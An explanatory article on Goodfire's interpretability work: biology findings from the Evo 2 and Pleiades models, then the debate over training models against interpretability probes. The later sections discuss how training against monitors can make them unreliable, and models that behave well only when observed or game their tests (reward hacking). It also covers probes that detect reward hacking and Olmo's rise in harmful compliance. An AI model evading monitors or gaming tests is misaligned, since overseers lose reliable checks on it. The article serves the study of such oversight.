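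The team checked many of these features by comparing where they were active with biologists' existing annotations. A feature could score well only if biologists had already labelled what it marks, so this part of the work recovered known facts almost by design. It still matters for the larger argument, because scientists would have little reason to trust a method's new findings if it missed well-known biology. Nature published the results in 2026 as part of the main paper on the model, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (Arc Institute, *Evo 2*, 2026).

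In August 2025 Goodfire reported that Evo 2's activations also reflect the tree of life, the pattern of descent that connects all species. Goodfire ran DNA from more than 2,400 species of bacteria through the model and averaged the layer 24 activations for each species into a single point. It then linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the distance between two species as the shortest path along these links. These distances correlated at 0.78 with distances on the standard evolutionary tree. The correlation rose to 0.98 when Goodfire trained a projection of the activations into a few dimensions to match the tree and tested it on whole branches left out of the training.

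Two participants in ARENA, a training course in AI safety, tried to reproduce this in four and a half days. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) reports that they found the same kind of structure, but much more weakly, with correlations of 0.38 for the paths and 0.50 for the projection. They measured the second correlation on the same species they had used to fit the projection, which usually inflates a result, so the true gap from the original result may be larger. They suspect the weaker result comes from their choice of species, which they took from three chunks of a public dataset and which may have covered the tree unevenly. Goodfire had not specified which species it used.

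The meaning of the structure is also unclear. Related bacteria tend to have similar proportions of each DNA letter and similar frequencies of short sequences. A model that tracked only these statistics could place relatives near each other without representing ancestry. Comparing Evo 2 with distances calculated directly from the statistics would help distinguish the two explanations, but the replication didn't include that comparison. Either way, biologists already had the tree, so this result also recovered known facts.

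The tree could also mislead people who look for new facts in such models. Biologists at Arcadia Science, a research company, have called biological foundation models "beefed-up versions" of the comparative studies that Joseph Felsenstein discussed in 1985. Felsenstein warned that related species are not independent evidence, because they inherit many traits from common ancestors. Similarly, a model feature that seems to indicate what a gene does might only indicate the group of species in which that gene is common.

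### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026 Goodfire reported a possible sign of Alzheimer's disease in the blood that biologists did not already know about. Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the bloodstream, and these carry chemical tags called methyl groups, which help control which genes are active. The company Prima Mente had trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, on human DNA that included such fragments and their tags. It then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to recognise Alzheimer's in blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. The patients and the healthy people were similar in age and sex.

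In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire's scientists report that probes could accurately read both the methylation and the length of a fragment from Pleiades's last layer. To see which of the two the classifier relied on, they trained an SAE and estimated how much each of its features contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The scientists had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's.

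They then tested the idea without Pleiades. They computed seven simple measures of fragment length, such as the average length and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. From these 2,478 candidates they kept the 11 that proved useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training data, and used them in a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. They built similar models from methylation and from the types of cell the fragments came from, and tested all the models on 25 people from another study, called OPTIMA.

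The results are in AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

| Information used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

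Fragment length did best on its own, but 25 people are too few to be confident in that result. Its true performance could be only slightly better than guessing, and the intervals for fragment length and methylation overlap widely. Goodfire's mid-2026 page *Life Sciences* nevertheless describes the new biomarker as "outperforming prior biomarker classes" and as the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. On this evidence, the biomarker is a new hypothesis that has passed one small test.

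Goodfire's scientists are more careful in the original report. They say that fragment length may track the disease itself or may only be correlated with something else that differs between the groups. For instance, how a laboratory stores and processes blood can change fragment lengths. The second group makes an accidental correlation less likely, since its members differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them, but both groups came from studies in Oxford. The model also failed to detect Parkinson's disease, with an AUROC of 0.51. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, though a model that relied on some quirk of the Alzheimer's samples would probably fail on Parkinson's samples too.

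A simpler analysis might have found the same biomarker. Cancer researchers were already using fragment lengths to detect tumours, so someone could have tried them for Alzheimer's without a large model. Goodfire argues that there are too many possible signals to test, and that its scientists could tell which to try first by looking inside Pleiades, which it calls "hypothesis triage". This claim is reasonable, and more modest than saying that only interpretability could have found the biomarker. To show that interpretability saves effort, Goodfire would need to compare it with an ordinary search through the same data, starting from the measures that cancer researchers use.

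Goodfire said in January that tests on larger groups were under way. Its mid-2026 page still cited only the one independent group.

### Predicting the effects of genetic variants

Goodfire's most accurate biological results came in April 2026, from work with the Mayo Clinic on which DNA changes, or variants, cause disease. Goodfire has disclosed that Mayo has a financial interest in the technology. Doctors look up variants in a public database named ClinVar, but the effects of about 2 million of its 4.2 million entries are unknown.

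Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes a probe that compares Evo 2's activations on the normal sequence with those on the altered one. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter variants. It also reached 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, although its training data included none. Evo 2 itself was not trained on any human genetic variation. These results are much stronger evidence than the Alzheimer's study that a scientific model contains useful information.

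The accuracy figure is weaker evidence on whether people can learn new science from a model, because it measures agreement with classifications that ClinVar already contained. To explain a prediction, Goodfire used more probes, each for a known kind of biological element, and measured how much the variant changed their outputs. A language model then turned these changes into a written explanation. On 154 well-studied variants, another language model rated these explanations 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for explanations that used only basic facts about the variant.

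Goodfire points out that such probes can find only known mechanisms. The project therefore produces new hypotheses about individual variants in terms that biologists already use, and each hypothesis must still be tested by experiment. Goodfire suggests that SAEs might find other mechanisms.

In August 2026 a Goodfire researcher tried a similar method on a protein model. *MAPS scores held-out missense at 0.9482 AUROC*, by ching-goodfire, describes a test on 12,565 variants in proteins not closely related to any in the training data. This guards against a probe merely recognising familiar proteins. But ching-goodfire notes that the published results do not directly compare the method with established tools such as AlphaMissense, so it is unclear whether it improves on them.

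The biological findings have drawn little public response outside Goodfire and its partners. The ARENA replication is the most detailed check, but it was a course project done under time pressure. Arcadia's comparison concerns biological models in general. Other researchers have started to use Evo 2 in a similar way, and *Evo 2 Predicts Cardiomyopathy-Associated Variants and Elucidates Their Underlying Mechanisms*, a preprint from May 2026, applies it to variants in genes linked to heart muscle disease. Of the findings, the Alzheimer's biomarker most needs an independent test, but no outside group appears to have published one.

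## Should interpretability be used to steer training?

Goodfire's biological work studies models that have already finished training. McGrath also wants to use interpretability earlier, to influence what a model learns. McGrath calls this intentional design and argued for it in the February 2026 essay on Goodfire's blog that also named scientific abundance. The essay set off a dispute, because many people in AI safety want to keep interpretability out of training so that they can trust it when they check the trained model.

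### What intentional design means

McGrath says developers now shape models by guess-and-check. They choose data and an objective, train the model, evaluate it, adjust the setup and train again, hoping their evaluations catch everything they care about. He proposes using interpretability to see what each training example would teach the model, so that developers can choose which of those lessons it learns.

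The essay's example is a text that works through basic arithmetic in pirate speech. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic, but it also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. With ordinary training, developers can't get one change without the other.

Models learn by gradient descent. For each example, the computer works out how small changes to the model would improve its predictions, and then makes those changes. The same calculation gives a gradient for the activations, and McGrath breaks this gradient down using the features of an SAE. If $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $\beta_{i,t}$ is how active the feature is at word $t$, and $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the gradient there, then the feature's score for a text of $T$ words is

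$$a_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta_{i,t}\,(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{g}_t).$$

A score far from zero suggests that training on the text would affect that feature strongly. SAE features can be labeled automatically, so the scores give a readable list of what a model would learn from the text. For the pirate text, the list included pirate speech, but also encouraging language and transitional phrases that begin with "So", which nobody meant to teach. McGrath calls the method "somewhat hacky" and says intentional design will need much better ones.

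If a user then complains about the pirate speech, a program could match the complaint to the pirate labels and keep those changes out of the model. McGrath says that simply deleting the pirate part of each update fails. The text is still full of pirate speech, so learning to talk like a pirate still helps the model predict it, and the model learns to do so in another way.

McGrath therefore advises against fighting gradient descent. *Don't Fight Backprop*, a 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview with McGrath and Balsam, explains that developers should instead change the training problem so that the model naturally learns the lesson they want. One example is preventative steering, which McGrath cites as an inspiration. Developers add the unwanted pattern, such as one for sounding like a pirate, to the model's activations during training. Because the model already sounds like a pirate, it gains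 little by learning to. The developers remove the pattern after training.

McGrath admits that there are simpler ways to avoid pirate speech, such as generating arithmetic texts without it. Intentional design would matter more when training teaches a model something nobody anticipates. He points to research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. He imagines a language model that reviews every training example and uses a written constitution to decide what the trained model should learn from each one.

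That is a long way off. McGrath says current techniques can shape fairly simple behaviours and rewire small circuits. In the interview, he gave the example of changing how a model handles days of the week. Adjusting Monday and then waiting for Tuesday to turn up in the data is little use, so developers need to understand how the model represents the days as a group.

McGrath also thinks intentional design would give interpretability the practical measure of success it has lacked. Researchers could check whether their tools make training produce the result they wanted.

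### The hallucination experiment

Goodfire's first demonstration followed the same month. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), including McGrath, used reinforcement learning to try to reduce hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Fact-checking is an expensive way to score responses. The team estimated that 300 training steps would cost about $344,000 if Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, checked the facts with web searches. Scoring with probes cost about $3,800.

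The team used Gemini to label a set of Gemma's answers and trained probes to predict the labels from Gemma's activations. One probe finds factual claims and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma chooses whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes the retraction or correction. Two more probes estimate whether this solves the problem. The reward combines their score with scores for legibility and staying on topic.

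During training, the reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the original Gemma that read the new text. The model being trained could therefore raise its score only by writing something different, not by changing its own activations.

The full system hallucinated 58 percent less than the original Gemma. This figure is for the trained model with the probes still running. They check its answers as it writes, and choose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The reduction has three parts:

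| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims | 10 |
| Corrections inserted in an answer improve the rest of it | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions deal with the false claims themselves | 13 |

Retraining alone reduced hallucinations by only 10 percent. Without retraining, Gemma reduced them by roughly 31 percent when it used the probes and inserted its own corrections. Much of the benefit therefore came from using probes to monitor the model, which critics of intentional design don't object to.

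The trained model made almost exactly as many factual claims per answer as before, so it had not simply become more evasive. Its scores on standard tests barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on one general knowledge test. Gemini labelled the training data and also graded the final answers, which could hide mistakes it made in both tasks, although the team also checked the results by hand.

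The probes also outperformed Gemma's own grading. When the team used each to choose among 256 attempted corrections, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations evidently contained useful information that its grades did not reflect.

The most important result for the dispute is that the probes still worked after training. The detection probes found 56 percent of the false claims when run on the trained model's activations, and 85 percent of the claims they flagged were false. The reward probes are a better test, because training optimised for their scores and never for those of the detection probes. The reward probes selected good corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the original's, though the team checked this in only one training run.

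Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a blog post about the paper, calls this a first encouraging sign that developers can train with some interpretability tools without spoiling them for evaluation. That seems fair for this setup, though Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training might change the result. The result also doesn't show that a probe for deception would remain usable after similar training.

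### Tracing behaviour to training examples

The hallucination experiment used probes as an ordinary reward and did not sort out what each example taught. Goodfire came closer to that part of the essay in work on preference training for Olmo 3, an open language model from the research institute Ai2. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Ai2 publishes Olmo's data, training recipes and intermediate versions, so Goodfire could change one part of the process and measure the effect. Ai2 described the results in September 2026.

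Preference training had made Olmo more capable, but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the increased compliance to training pairs in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one did not. It then tested changes meant to reduce harmful compliance while keeping the improvements.

Goodfire's method also found that preference training made Olmo more likely to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Nobody would have thought to test for this, so it supports McGrath's claim that interpretability can reveal lessons researchers weren't looking for.

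*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) tested such predictions with the same preference data on another model, Llama 3.1 8B. The better of its two methods predicted the changes in behaviour with an $r^2$ of 0.9.

When developers use interpretability to find bad examples and then change the data, the model never receives a score from the interpretability tool. This probably puts much less optimization pressure on the tool than using a probe as the reward does.

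### The case for keeping interpretability as a test

If developers train a model to give answers that look honest, those answers are weak evidence that it is honest. Interpretability could provide better evidence, as long as training has not shaped what the tools measure. Amodei has proposed using it as a held-out test, a check that developers keep out of training.

Training a model against a detector can make the detector unreliable. If developers train on an interpretability tool's readings and the readings improve, the model may be safer or the tool may have stopped working, and developers can't tell which from the readings alone. A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, pointed out that developers who train on a model's behaviour can still check its written reasoning and, beyond that, its internals. If they train on the internals too, they may have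 no independent check left. Losing that check would matter most for a very capable model that had learned to behave well when observed.

The same commenter worried that AI companies tend to adopt a useful technique unless someone has shown that it does harm. The commenter thought the companies should have to show that it is safe first.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a LessWrong post that defends this kind of training, quotes a blunt version of the objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The post agrees but argues that some ways of training may reduce misalignment a lot while doing little damage to interpretability. If so, the dispute is largely about the size of the two effects, which experiments can measure.

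Satya Benson (2026) raised the objection to Goodfire's plan in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* on February 6, the day after the company announced its third funding round. Benson wrote that the plan appeared to be a case of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a common name for training on interpretability, and asked whether Goodfire was managing the risks properly. In the comments, Benson said that choosing among the parts of an update seems different from penalising whatever a detector finds, but did not know whether the difference mattered.

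The commenter JBlack answered that it would matter only if developers could correctly interpret every part, which they can't. This is a serious problem for the method in the pirate example, because an SAE always leaves some of the activations unexplained.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes was more hopeful about the general idea. He argued that human compassion works somewhat like a reward connected to a person's inner beliefs. People feel good when they believe a friend they can't see is happy, and this doesn't wear off with age. Byrnes took no position on Goodfire, and thought that building something similar into AI would probably require theory quite different from Goodfire's work.

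### Who would pay for it?

In another LessWrong discussion that month, about Goodfire's incentives, one critic could not see how investors would get their money back unless Goodfire helped the leading AI companies train their models. The critic expected Goodfire to end up selling these companies ways to train on internals, and thought the most likely route was for one of them to buy Goodfire after first being a customer or partner.

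McGrath replied that the leading companies would be "terrible customers". There are only a few of them, and each would want exclusive rights, so a deal would have to be enormous. A company paying that much would have a strong reason to develop the technique itself, and Goodfire would struggle to help install it without revealing how it worked. McGrath also agreed with a commenter who said that intentional design was one of several directions at Goodfire and not crucial to its profits.

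Some of Goodfire's publicity suggests a larger role. The podcast Latent Space introduced an interview with two of McGrath's colleagues by describing the company's "core bet", which included eventually using interpretability during training.

McGrath said that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence, and would endorse these techniques in a risky setting, such as training a frontier model, only with a strong solution to the problem of keeping a valid test. But McGrath declined to rule out leading AI companies as customers. Goodfire might want to sell them tools for monitoring finished models, or techniques with limited effects on capabilities, such as ways to reduce hallucinations. It might also find a training method good enough to deserve wide use, though McGrath admitted not having worked out how such a method would reach the companies that needed it.

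These answers partly reassured the critic, who agreed that the research was worth doing but doubted that Goodfire was the right organisation to do it. One reason was that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which restrict criticism of a company. McGrath called the concern fair and said Goodfire's standard paperwork no longer included these agreements.

### Can developers train with some tools and test with others?

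McGrath takes the worry about the held-out test seriously and suggests using different tools for training and testing. Tools used in training run constantly, so they must use little compute, and SAEs might suit that job. Developers need to test a model thoroughly only once before release, so they could use slower methods for testing. McGrath suggests AI agents that run their own interpretability experiments, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

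This works only if training on the first set of tools leaves the second set reliable. McGrath notes that tools built on the same assumptions about how networks store concepts may fail together, and he calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical. The hallucination experiment doesn't settle this, because it checked the same family of probes before and after training. A more direct test would be to train on one kind of tool and see whether a very different kind still detects the problem.

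Neel Nanda, of DeepMind's interpretability team, thinks researchers should run such experiments. He defended the research on LessWrong as a normal part of AI safety that he and others had already worked on. His defence isn't entirely independent, since McGrath's essay thanks him, among others, for comments.

Nanda argues that some goals are easier to specify through a model's internals than through its behaviour, such as whether it acted for the right reasons or only because it knew someone was watching. All training already optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and Nanda sees no basic reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for internals. Nanda does not yet trust any lie detector for AI, and so doubts that the held-out test is worth much for now. If training spoils one tool, others may still work.

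Nanda finds some uses more worrying than others:

- Retraining a probe again and again during training worries Nanda more than using a fixed one, because it could eventually leave a model that probes can't read.
- Training for safety may do more damage to safety checks than training for ordinary skills. Nanda is relaxed about using internals to teach a model tidier code or a user's language and culture, but thinks that using them to stop a model from cheating at its tasks might make deception harder to detect in general.
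- Interventions are more likely to fail when a model can do well only by getting around them. Nanda is more hopeful about cases where training could go either of two ways and needs only a push towards the better one, which is close to McGrath's principle of not fighting gradient descent.

Nanda also expected these methods to stay out of frontier training for some time because the training systems are hard to change. This was the weakest part of the argument. One commenter pointed out that a company could add a probe's score to the reward in the last stage of training, and another estimated that this would take a few days at most. Nanda conceded that the change would be only "fairly annoying", but still doubted that companies would bother without a large benefit.

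### Goodfire's work at OpenAI

Nine months later, Goodfire agreed to place researchers at OpenAI, one of the companies McGrath had called terrible customers. OpenAI announced the arrangement on November 16, 2026, as part of its programme of outside assessments. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the researchers will use Goodfire's platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". Their findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers to use in making safety improvements, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

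Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the help but thought it looked a lot like contract work. A comparison with Apollo Research, another assessor in the programme, supports this view. Apollo will test specific claims about whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and publish its conclusions in two reports. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme as a whole seemed much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

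The LessWrong critic was therefore largely right about where Goodfire would find work. The critic's guess about a purchase was also close. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, and according to Mowshowitz, Goodfire reportedly turned it down.

The more serious prediction, that Goodfire would help a leading company train on internals, has not come true on the public evidence. Monitoring a training run means looking for signs of trouble, and debugging means finding their cause. Neither requires rewarding a model for its score on a probe. Goodfire had just published research of this kind in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). The paper, with McGrath as a senior author, describes probes that detect when a model is gaming its tests. McGrath had said in February that Goodfire might sell monitoring tools to leading companies.

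The boundary is not completely secure, though. OpenAI's third aim, "alignment", is broad enough to include training on internals. Even without a probe in the reward, researchers who keep adjusting a training run until the probes detect no problems are gradually optimising against those probes. The risk is smaller if OpenAI uses the findings to correct faulty data, as Goodfire did with Olmo, and reserves some interpretability tools for a final test.
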